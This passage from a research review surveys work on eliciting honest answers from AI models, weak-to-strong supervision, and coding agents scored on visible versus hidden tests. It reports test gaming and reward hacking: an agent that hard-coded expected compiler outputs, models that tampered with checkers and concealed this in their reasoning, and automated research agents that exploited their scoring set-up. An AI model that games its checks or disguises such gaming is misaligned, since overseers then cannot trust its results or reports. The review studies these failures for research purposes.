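Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the definition of "indifferent". A training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Once the proof shows that a simulator is optimal in training, it follows almost immediately that an indifferent method may produce one. The theorem gives no probability that it will. Even a method that always produced an honest agent would count as indifferent if its developers had no grounds for ruling out the simulator.

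Friedl and colleagues state the result more broadly in their abstract than in the theorem, saying that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. A method that scores only behaviour can still favour one kind of agent through its inductive bias, as in the mazes with extra dish grids. The theorem would not apply if developers knew that their method's bias favoured honesty. Experiments, such as those in the next section, are needed to show how models generalise from imperfect labels.

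The theorems also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues worry that this assumption may be false. People think about the vault in terms of diamonds and robbers, whereas a predictor might represent only what is at each point in space, or use concepts that people don't have. It may then be hard even to define an honest answer to a question about the diamond. Dropping the assumption would probably make honesty harder to achieve, so relying on it doesn't weaken the negative result much.

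Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing else that influences its reward. A model that argues for its answer can change the evaluator's mind, so the theorem does not cover the models in the previous section that learned to appear correct.

### Predicting behaviour when the goal is known

Watching an agent for longer may not be enough to tell whether it is honest or a simulator. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much a developer can learn from such observations. They begin with an easier case, in which the developer knows the agent's goal and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. Even then, its behaviour in a new environment may be unpredictable.

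Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which was good in 40% of the training patients. The AI will now treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug keeps at the good level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that agree on everything observable in training but give these recovery rates:

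| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Training, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Good blood pressure for everyone, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Good blood pressure for everyone, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models predict different outcomes for the other 60% of patients if their blood pressure were good, a case that never appeared in training. An AI that has learned the first model will choose B and one that has learned the second will choose A, though their earlier behaviour gives no way to tell them apart.

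Sometimes the observations are enough. Write z for good blood pressure and P_A and P_B for the frequencies observed under each treatment. In this simple case, Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues says that the developer can rule out treatment A if

P_B(recovered and z) > P_A(recovered and z) + 1 − P_A(z)

The left side is the worst result for B, in which no patient outside the observed group recovers. The right side is the best result for A, in which all of them recover. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the developer can't rule out A. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and that 80% of all patients had it and recovered on B, compared with 30% on A. The worst result for B would then be 0.8 and the best for A would be 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the AI would certainly not choose A.

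However, the developer has to know what will change. By Theorem 3, if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out either treatment.

The limits are wider still if the AI might have learned a proxy goal. In the original example, B's advantage over A in the new environment could be as low as −0.4. If the AI instead pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health, the lower limit falls to −0.64. With no assumption about how the two measures are related, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

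The two sets of results concern different unknowns. Bellot and colleagues mostly fix the goal and leave the agent's model of the world uncertain, while the evaluation simulator has an accurate model but the wrong goal. Developers of real systems usually have to deal with both unknowns.

### Training methods that favour honest answers

Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favor the direct translator. One idea is to have a person operate the vault and then label what happened. The operator knows about his own tampering, so he can label cases that would fool anyone watching. A reporter that simulates a typical observer would get those cases wrong. But a reporter could simulate an observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would pass the training and still miss a trick that no person could understand.

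*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a language model to have a second, honest persona, following a similar principle. The outside model that helps create the training data has information on whether biased or unbiased instructions produced each answer. A reviewer who read only the answers would lack this information, so simulating such a reviewer is not enough to do well.

Another idea is to penalise some property of the reporter, such as its complexity. This might favour the translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. However, the dictionary grows with the predictor's model of the world, and the model of human reasoning does not, so the simulator could be simpler for a large enough predictor.

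A penalty on using the predictor's last computations seems a more promising way to favor the translator, but it can fail. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, while the simulator usually has to wait until the predictor has also worked out whether people will notice. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample in which a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that he will take it, so the simulator can answer first.

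They also considered checking the reporter's answers for consistency across many situations, and thought some check of this kind might work. They reject a method if they can describe even one plausible system for which it fails, however unlikely. Like Theorem 5.2, their counterexamples show that a method can fail but not how often it would.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building the preference for facts into the data. Their system would distinguish the statement "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". When it explained why someone wrote X, it would always have to consider whether X was true. Developers could then ask about X itself rather than what a person would write. The researchers expect the system to learn facts because one fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what many people wrote.

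The authors accept that this argument for a helpful inductive bias needs testing. They have not yet specified an algorithm for sorting the data into the two kinds of statement. They also acknowledge that their design does not fully solve eliciting latent knowledge, since the network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a more modest proposal on language models, which is to describe the evaluator in each training prompt and then describe an ideal evaluator in prompts after training. In one experiment, a model judged users' answers to simple additions. If a user's answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, models trained this way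 agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the improvement.

Whenever the reward for agreeing was less than 1, honesty already received more reward during training. The models therefore had to continue a trend they had seen, which is easier than answering questions that no evaluator could check.

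### Feedback on internal workings

A translator and a simulator that give the same answers must still compute them differently. Feedback that depends on those computations could therefore favour one over the other, and Theorem 5.2 would not apply to a method known to favour one in this way.

Some evidence suggests that current models contain the relevant information. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) note that language models sometimes assert falsehoods while internally representing the right answer. They adjusted the models' internal activity without retraining them, and honesty improved in six of seven models on a test that separates honesty from knowledge. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with feedback from a detector that reads internal activity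 can make models honest but does not guarantee it.

The original ambiguity can also recur in the detector. Developers usually fit a detector or probe to examples whose answers they know. If these are all easy programs, it may detect what a reviewer would think of a program instead of whether the program works, because the two match in every example used to fit it.

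## Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

According to Friedl and colleagues' theorem, correct feedback may produce an evaluation simulator, but the theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. Researchers can get some evidence by training a capable model on labels they know are partly wrong, then checking how many of the mistakes it repeats.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this experiment at OpenAI with a small language model as the supervisor. They trained the small model on true answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels and scored both models against the true answers. The evaluator (the supervisor) lacks information that the agent (the student) may have, because a larger model has usually learned more before this training begins. When the student ends up more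 accurate than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues call it *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

### The share of the gap recovered

A student that beats its supervisor may still do worse than it would have done with correct labels. To measure this, Burns and colleagues train another copy of the large model on true answers and treat its accuracy as a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

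PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would score 0. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the PGR was typically about 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. It was usually about 0.1 when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, as a reward model does, although this task is the closest of the three to how developers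 use human feedback.

The researchers also trained the student on a mix of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, which helped a lot on the language tasks. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 but the student leans towards "no", which counts as 0. With equal weights, the student trains towards 0.35, so it can keep answering "no". Mixing raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

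### How a student can surpass its supervisor

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already has much of the knowledge it needs, so the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tries to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by training on labels from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. It proposes that the two models have different knowledge, so the student can combine what it learns from the labels with what it already had.

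A student can also learn something its supervisor cannot. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove this in *From Linear to Nonlinear* for data that contains easy and hard signals. In a picture of a dog, for example, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. Their weak model does no better than guessing on examples that contain only hard signals.

The student can still learn the hard signal. Suppose a supervisor sorts 1,000 pictures of dogs and cats, of which 400 show only a face, 500 show a face and a tail, and 100 show only a tail. It labels every picture with a face correctly and guesses on the other 100, so about 950 labels are right. Of the 600 pictures with a tail, about 550 have the right label. A student that can tell the two kinds of tail apart can learn from those 600 pictures which kind belongs to dogs, and then classify the 100 pictures its supervisor guessed on.

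The advantage can disappear if the student trains until it fits every label, because it then fits the 50 wrong ones too. Oh and colleagues prove that a student with plenty of data can reach almost perfect accuracy early in training. In their experiments, the student's accuracy fell back to about the supervisor's level when training continued.

Other explanations rely on the student having more capacity than its supervisor or on stronger penalties against complicated rules. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) looks for a cause that needs neither by studying a student that is trained to convergence and chooses from the same class of rules as its supervisor.

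In the dog and cat example, training can fail in two ways. If no picture shows both a face and a tail, the labels on the tail pictures are random, and the student learns nothing about tails from them. If the supervisor instead calls every picture without a face a cat, its mistakes follow a rule that the student can learn and repeat. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) cites both problems, what the supervisor cannot represent and the errors it passes on, as reasons students fall short of the ceiling.

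Burns and colleagues found clear signs that their students copied the supervisor's mistakes. The students' rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of its mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the true labels.

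Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained on weak labels in the ordinary way would imitate its supervisor perfectly given unlimited data, much as the theorem about learnable mistakes predicts, but their training was far from that limit. Larger students also repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, so a small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to learn.

### Supervisors that meet unfamiliar data

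In the experiments above, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested supervisors that label a different kind of data. They trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the stronger model trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor.

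Their remedy is to use several supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree. Training then alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the supervisors' weights, giving more weight to supervisors whose labels better fit the student's predictions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and all rows except the last involve a distribution shift.

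| Images to label | Supervisor | Student with one supervisor | Student with three weighted supervisors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals at new camera sites | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Ordinary photographs | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

Weighting the supervisors raised the average PGR in the three unfamiliar settings from 0.02 to 0.16, so most of the gap remained. Some results on text had a much higher PGR, but the gaps there were small. On one set of medical exam questions, the supervisor scored 25.7% and the ceiling model 27.6%, so a gain of 0.8 percentage points gave a PGR of 0.43.

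The method needs true labels to train the supervisors on familiar data, but the student trains on unfamiliar data without true labels. The method usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor. Jeon and colleagues warn that their supervisors mostly differed only in random seed, which may not capture how much human experts differ. Weighting also can't remove a mistake that every supervisor makes.

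### Using only some of the labels

A student may do better if it isn't trained on its supervisor's labels for questions it can already answer. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a classifier to estimate the probability that the student can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

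With GPT-2 as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, this raised the PGR from 0.46 to 0.65 on science questions, from 0.04 to 0.15 on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from 0.21 to 0.35 on questions about everyday situations. Mixing in the student's own answers on every question, as Burns and colleagues had done, gave a PGR of −0.11 on the yes-or-no questions, so the result depends on when the student relies on its own answers.

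The student needs no true labels for the questions it trains on, but the classifier needs true labels from another set of questions. For that set, Lang, Huang and Li used school science questions. They then measured how often the classifier gave a higher score to a question the student could answer than to one it couldn't, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier reached 89% on the other science questions but 48% on school mathematics problems, so it didn't help show when to trust the student in mathematics.

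Uzunoğlu and colleagues judge the supervisor's labels instead. Their *trust function* is a small network that estimates the probability that an answer is correct from the supervisor's internal activity at the end of that answer. They train it on questions with known answers, apply it to new questions, and keep only the labels it rates highest. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four students when trained on randomly chosen weak labels, the most trusted weak labels, or the same number of true labels.

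| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call a result near-lossless if it isn't significantly different from the result of training on true labels. In question answering, five of the eight combinations of supervisor and student met this standard, and one did significantly better than with true labels. In mathematics, half of the combinations met the standard. In chess, the Qwen students often did better than with true labels, but the larger OLMo2 students did much worse.

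Their measure of recovery starts from the student's accuracy before training, so it is not the PGR. The mathematics student in the table had an accuracy of 18.9% before any training, which would already amount to a PGR of 0.63 because its supervisor was so weak. Their measure counts that starting accuracy as zero recovery. For the OLMo2 student in chess, which started from 0, their measure is 76%, higher than the PGR of (41.5 − 28.5) / (54.5 − 28.5) = 0.5.

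One reason weak labels could beat true ones is that the trust function selects different examples. In chess, it favoured easier puzzles, which helped the smaller students. Some official solutions were also not the best moves. About 5% of the trusted moves differed from the official solution, and a chess program often rated these moves as stronger. Replacing them with the official moves slightly lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy, from 44.1% to 43.6%.

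Trained students can also supervise other models. In a chain of Qwen models, each student labelled chess puzzles for the next larger model, and the largest reached 48.2%.

The method needs true labels to train the trust function. These labels came from other sets of questions for question answering and mathematics, and from a separate part of the same puzzle collection for chess. The trust function became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that the method does not apply where no true labels exist.

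### Errors that the student inherits

A less accurate supervisor can produce a better student if its errors are ones the student can't learn. Suppose a student predicts house prices from floor area alone. One valuer's errors depend on the day of the week, which is unrelated to floor area, so they average out and the student doesn't learn them. Another valuer makes smaller errors on average but always overvalues large houses, so the student learns to overvalue them too.

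In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out this effect for students that learn linearly, using squared error. In one of their examples, two supervisors have the same average error of 5, but one produces a student with an error of 3 and the other a student with an error of 6. These numbers could arise if the supervisor's error splits into parts of 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with true labels. A student that inherits only the smaller part then has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that inherits only the larger part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6.

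Unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell which case applies. Li and Cai construct an example with three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor labels each input 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and the student, which can use *u* and *z* but not *v*, learns 2*u* + *z*. The true value is either *u*/2 + *v* or −(*u*/2 + *v*).

| True value | Supervisor's average squared error | Student's average squared error |
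|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In the first case, the supervisor's error is 1.5u + z, which has a mean square of 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. Training a student on the supervisor's labels makes things worse in this case and better in the second. Someone without the true values would see the same features, labels and student predictions in both cases, however much data they collected.

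A fairly small number of true labels can settle how much weight to give each supervisor. If nothing is known about how *m* supervisors were trained, Li and Cai's estimate of the best weights leads to an average extra error of at most

(m − 1)v₀² / n

where *n* is the number of true labels and v₀² is an upper limit on their average squared size. With five supervisors and 400 true labels, the extra error is at most 1% of v₀². The number of labels needed does not grow with the complexity of the student. Li and Cai tested their results only on synthetic data, and the theory does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, which is not linear.

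### Small models in place of people

Burns and colleagues intended the small model to stand in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. However, the experimenters had the true answers throughout, and used them to train the supervisor, set the ceiling and compare methods. To limit the effect of choosing methods this way, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of their development work. Held-out tests like these aren't possible for a task on which people can't judge the answers.

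A recent attempt to automate this research shows how much even indirect access to the answers can help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a small Qwen student to predict which chat answers people would prefer. Two researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of adjusting known methods. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days. They couldn't see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against those labels.

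Some agents exploited this set-up. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers disqualified such entries. The best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method made coding results worse. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out what the model knew.

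The students may also have learned the tasks before the experiment. Questions like those in the language tasks appear on the internet with good human answers, so the pretraining data may have included them. Burns and colleagues found that, for the largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples often worked about as well as training on true labels. Pretraining would help less if people were supervising a system on tasks that no human had done well.

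Some evidence suggests this is not the whole explanation. Burns and colleagues had a small image classifier supervise a larger vision model pretrained on unlabelled images, and the larger model still clearly outperformed its supervisor. But images alone may teach object recognition quite well, and it is less clear that pretraining would teach a model to recognise, say, a subtle security flaw that experts miss.

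The third difference is that language models may be much better at predicting, and so imitating, people's mistakes than a small classifier's, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues therefore think their results may be too optimistic. They suggest testing this by having people with much less knowledge, such as eight-year-olds, supervise current models on questions the researchers can answer.

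### Questions nobody can check

The positive results show that a student can be more accurate than its supervisor. Real training often stops well short of perfect imitation, and a student can use what it has already learned to correct some of the wrong labels. This gives some reason for optimism about questions that people answer badly, if the model has learned the subject well and people's mistakes are hard to predict.

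They are much weaker evidence about whether a particular answer is right. In the earlier example, the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student 72%. Suppose they answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 20. The student must be right on 16 of those and wrong on 4. But people without the correct answers would see only the 20 disagreements, and they would see the same number if the student were right on 4 and wrong on 16, which would make it 48% accurate.

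A student with a high PGR can still get answers wrong, because the ceiling is only the performance it reaches when trained on true labels. In the example, a PGR of 1 would still leave 20 wrong answers in 100. Calculating a PGR also requires true answers, so developers can measure it only on questions that someone can check.

Developers could measure the student's performance on questions they can check and assume that it does as well on harder ones, or train a trust function on the checkable questions and apply it to the rest. Both methods depend on the student's and supervisor's errors staying similar as the questions change. The classifier that worked on science questions failed on school mathematics, and its developers discovered the failure only by comparing its estimates with the known answers, which they could not do for questions they can't check.

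## Coding agents scored on tests they could see and tests they could not

Developers often score coding agents by the share of automated tests the agents' programs pass, because running a program and checking its output is easier than checking many other kinds of answer. But tests cover only some of the inputs a program will receive, and an agent that can read the tests may write a program that works on few other inputs.

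*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents' programs did on tests the agents could see and tests they couldn't. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for JSON data files (about 1,500 lines of code in the researchers' own version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. It writes code, runs the tests and revises. An average of 93 hidden tests then score the program.

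Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine features. In the database task, one visible test might join two tables, another might group rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The specification implies every combination and includes a statement that people will use the features together. The researchers' own versions pass both sets of tests, so the tasks are possible.

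The visible tests are a coarse objective because a program can pass them all even if its features work only separately. The hidden tests apply a refined target, which also requires the features to work together. In the mazes, agents could not have known about the later target. Here the agent can read it from the start, but its score on the visible tests doesn't depend on the part about combining features.

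Zhao and colleagues measure the difference with a gap:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

If a program passes 59 of 59 visible tests and 50 of 93 hidden ones, the gap between its pass rates is 100% − 53.8%, or about 46 percentage points. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that a program is good.

### Nearly full marks on the visible tests

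The researchers tested the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode with models that were current in early 2026. A separate search program decided which version of the code the agent worked on next. One search strategy revised a single version step by step. Another did the same but kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. A third branched out from the best version so far.

Visible scores were close to the maximum in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under all three strategies. Branching gave Codex its best hidden scores but gave OpenCode its largest gap, so no strategy was reliably better. Weaker models had larger gaps, almost entirely because they did worse on the hidden tests.

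The typical gap between visible and hidden scores stayed above zero as agents searched longer, and the largest gaps often grew. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score measured how fast a program ran on its own, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained when using it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher.

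Larger programs also tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size (the paper's abstract gives 28). On this trend, it would be about 50 points higher for the operating system kernel than for the JSON reader. But the trend accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so code size is a poor guide to the gap on any particular task.

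### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues call this the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They argue that a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests, so a positive gap shows reward hacking on the visible ones. But an agent can also fall short of a specification because it isn't skilled enough, much as a game-playing agent can fail because it has lost skill, not because it has the wrong goal.

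Suppose an agent writes a program without trying to game the tests, and each feature works in 95% of the situations where people use it. The agent fixes every failure it can see, so all the visible tests pass. A hidden test that uses eight features passes only if all eight work, which has a probability of 0.95^8, or about 66%. The gap between the visible and hidden scores is then about 34 points.

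Inability would explain why the gaps were larger for weaker models and for larger programs, which have more features that can interfere with one another. Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs also supports this explanation. Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but did not share the information they needed to work together. For this reason, one database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, and the researchers say the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests.

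Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap between visible and hidden test scores from 35 points to 9 on one database task, so the agent had been able to do better but had lacked a reason to. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, perhaps because the combinations were hard to get right.

Some agents gamed the tests. One that was supposed to write a C compiler instead stored the expected results for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program dropped the real compiler because it selected versions by visible score alone.

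Another C compiler shows that a gap between visible and hidden scores can appear even when nobody has gamed SpecBench's tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs and none of SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures came from accepting invalid programs. The standard collection checks only whether valid programs run correctly, so nothing had prompted the compiler's developers to fix this.

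The gap therefore measures how far the visible score overstates a program's quality. This helps a developer who can't read 50,000 lines of code and has to rely on the test report, but it doesn't show what caused the gap. The gap's size may offer a clue. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data, and runs that a judge labelled as gaming had much larger gaps. However, the judge was a language model that had seen the held-out scores, so the comparison is partly circular.

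### Tests that an honest program must fail

One way to rule out inability is to use tests that no program can pass without violating the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tests by changing those in existing coding benchmarks. For example, the specification might ask for a function that doubles a number, while a test expects it to turn 2 into 5. The researchers told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass is a sign of gaming.

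GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the impossible tasks taken from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short programming problems. On the software projects, more capable models generally gamed the tests more often, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one, whereas in SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. The two benchmarks used different models and tasks, but the contrast further suggests that much of SpecBench's gap comes from inability.

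Small changes to the set-up greatly affected how often agents gamed the tests. On one set of short problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when a stricter prompt told it to stop and point out faulty tests. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Agents that could read the tests but not change them did as well on the solvable tasks as before, though some still gamed the tests.

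*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 programming problems and hid about 30% of each problem's tests. On problems with clear specifications, nine programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers judged four of the nine to be honest attempts, and each of those four had failed only one hidden test. Three other programs passed every hidden test with shortcuts that would not work in general. Language models that read the code detected gaming better than the hidden tests did. But people mainly checked programs that one of the methods had flagged, so there could be cases that every method missed.

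### Training on a checker that the model can fool

Zhao and colleagues let their agents use the visible tests as feedback while they worked, but did not train any models. Training models on their visible-test scores could make gaming a habit that carries over to other tasks.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with a number puzzle in *Countdown-Code*. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, it can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 5 + 7. It returns one file with the puzzle and its answer and another with the code that checks the answer, and it can change either file. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checker accepts the answer. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. The researchers trained the model on the proxy reward, plus a small reward for correct formatting, and only recorded the true reward.

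| What the model does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle | 1 | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the puzzle or the checker so that a wrong answer passes | 1 | 0 |

These two rewards distinguish gaming from inability, which a gap between visible and hidden test scores does not, because a model that fails to find the answer gets neither.

Only two of eight small models learned to game the checker when the researchers trained them directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers then tried having models imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. The checker had accepted all of these solutions, but about 1.2% had gamed it. Models still gamed almost no puzzles after the imitation stage, but reinforcement learning then raised the rate sharply in some of them. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to game the checker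 without the imitation stage, ended up doing so on 96% of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did.

The habit carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem, then had another model judge which of the programs that passed were gaming the tests. They did not count a program as gaming just because it passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, since an ordinary bug can have the same result. The judge's verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of passing programs judged to be gaming rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. In the puzzles the model had tampered with the checker, but here it wrote the visible tests' answers into its programs.

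The best remedy was to remove the gamed solutions before the imitation stage, which required checking every solution once against the original puzzle. Qwen2.5-7B then hardly ever gamed the checker, and its true reward was the highest of any condition. Subtracting part of the reward when the model tampered reduced gaming to below 20% on the puzzles and from 38% to 15% on HumanEval. A strict instruction not to tamper stopped the gaming but reduced the true reward to zero.

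### A lenient checker and a strict one

In the puzzles, the model could edit the checker itself. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used a subtler weakness. They trained four models on hard programming contest problems and rewarded them for passing a lenient checker. Submitted code could interfere with how this checker recorded the results. A strict checker, used only to audit the models, ran the same tests but kept the submitted code separate from the scoring.

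In one experiment, the prompt described three known ways to interfere with the lenient checker. All four models passed the lenient checker increasingly often during training, while their pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Telling the models not to interfere delayed and somewhat reduced the problem, but didn't prevent it. In another experiment, the models learned about the lenient checker's weaknesses from documents before reinforcement learning, and the prompt did not mention those weaknesses. The lenient pass rate again rose above the strict one in all four models.

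The researchers told the models about the weaknesses in both experiments, so the results don't show how often ordinary training would lead to gaming. They do show that reinforcement learning can turn knowledge of a weakness into a habit of exploiting it. The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal the gaming, because in the second experiment it concealed or disguised about 30% of the gaming in two of the models and nearly all of it in the other two.

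A program that passes the lenient checker may fail the strict one for a reason unrelated to gaming, so Hu and colleagues counted a program as gaming only if its code also contained one of the three known methods. They inspected 400 programs from related experiments that met this definition, and all 400 were gaming. The inspection doesn't show how many cases of gaming the definition misses.

The strict checker can also be too generous, because it uses the same test inputs as the lenient one. A program that has memorised the answers to those inputs passes both checkers, and such memorisation accounts for most of the strict passes by two of the models in the second experiment. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that new inputs can reveal memorised answers but may not reveal a flaw in the scoring if the same faulty judge scores them.

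Models trained on weak tests do not always learn to game them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 problems. Some copies were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and others for passing about 105 additional tests per problem. An audit of the 2,821 programs that were rewarded under the original tests but failed the additional ones found real bugs in nearly half. But after 400 training steps, the two groups' scores on new problems differed by only 0.20 points.

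The original tests rewarded wrong programs about as often at the start of training as later, and the model had made the same mistakes before training. Zhang concludes that the tests probably rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to exploit the tests. The results cover only short problems, models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a fairly short training run. Larger models or longer training could give different results.

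### What a hidden test can establish

If a hidden test is correct, failing it shows that a program breaks the specification in at least one case, while passing it shows only that the program works in the case tested. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that training records can't show whether the program works in other cases if they contain only the checker's verdicts. As with a weak supervisor's labels, developers need evidence from outside the training signal to find out which passing programs are correct.

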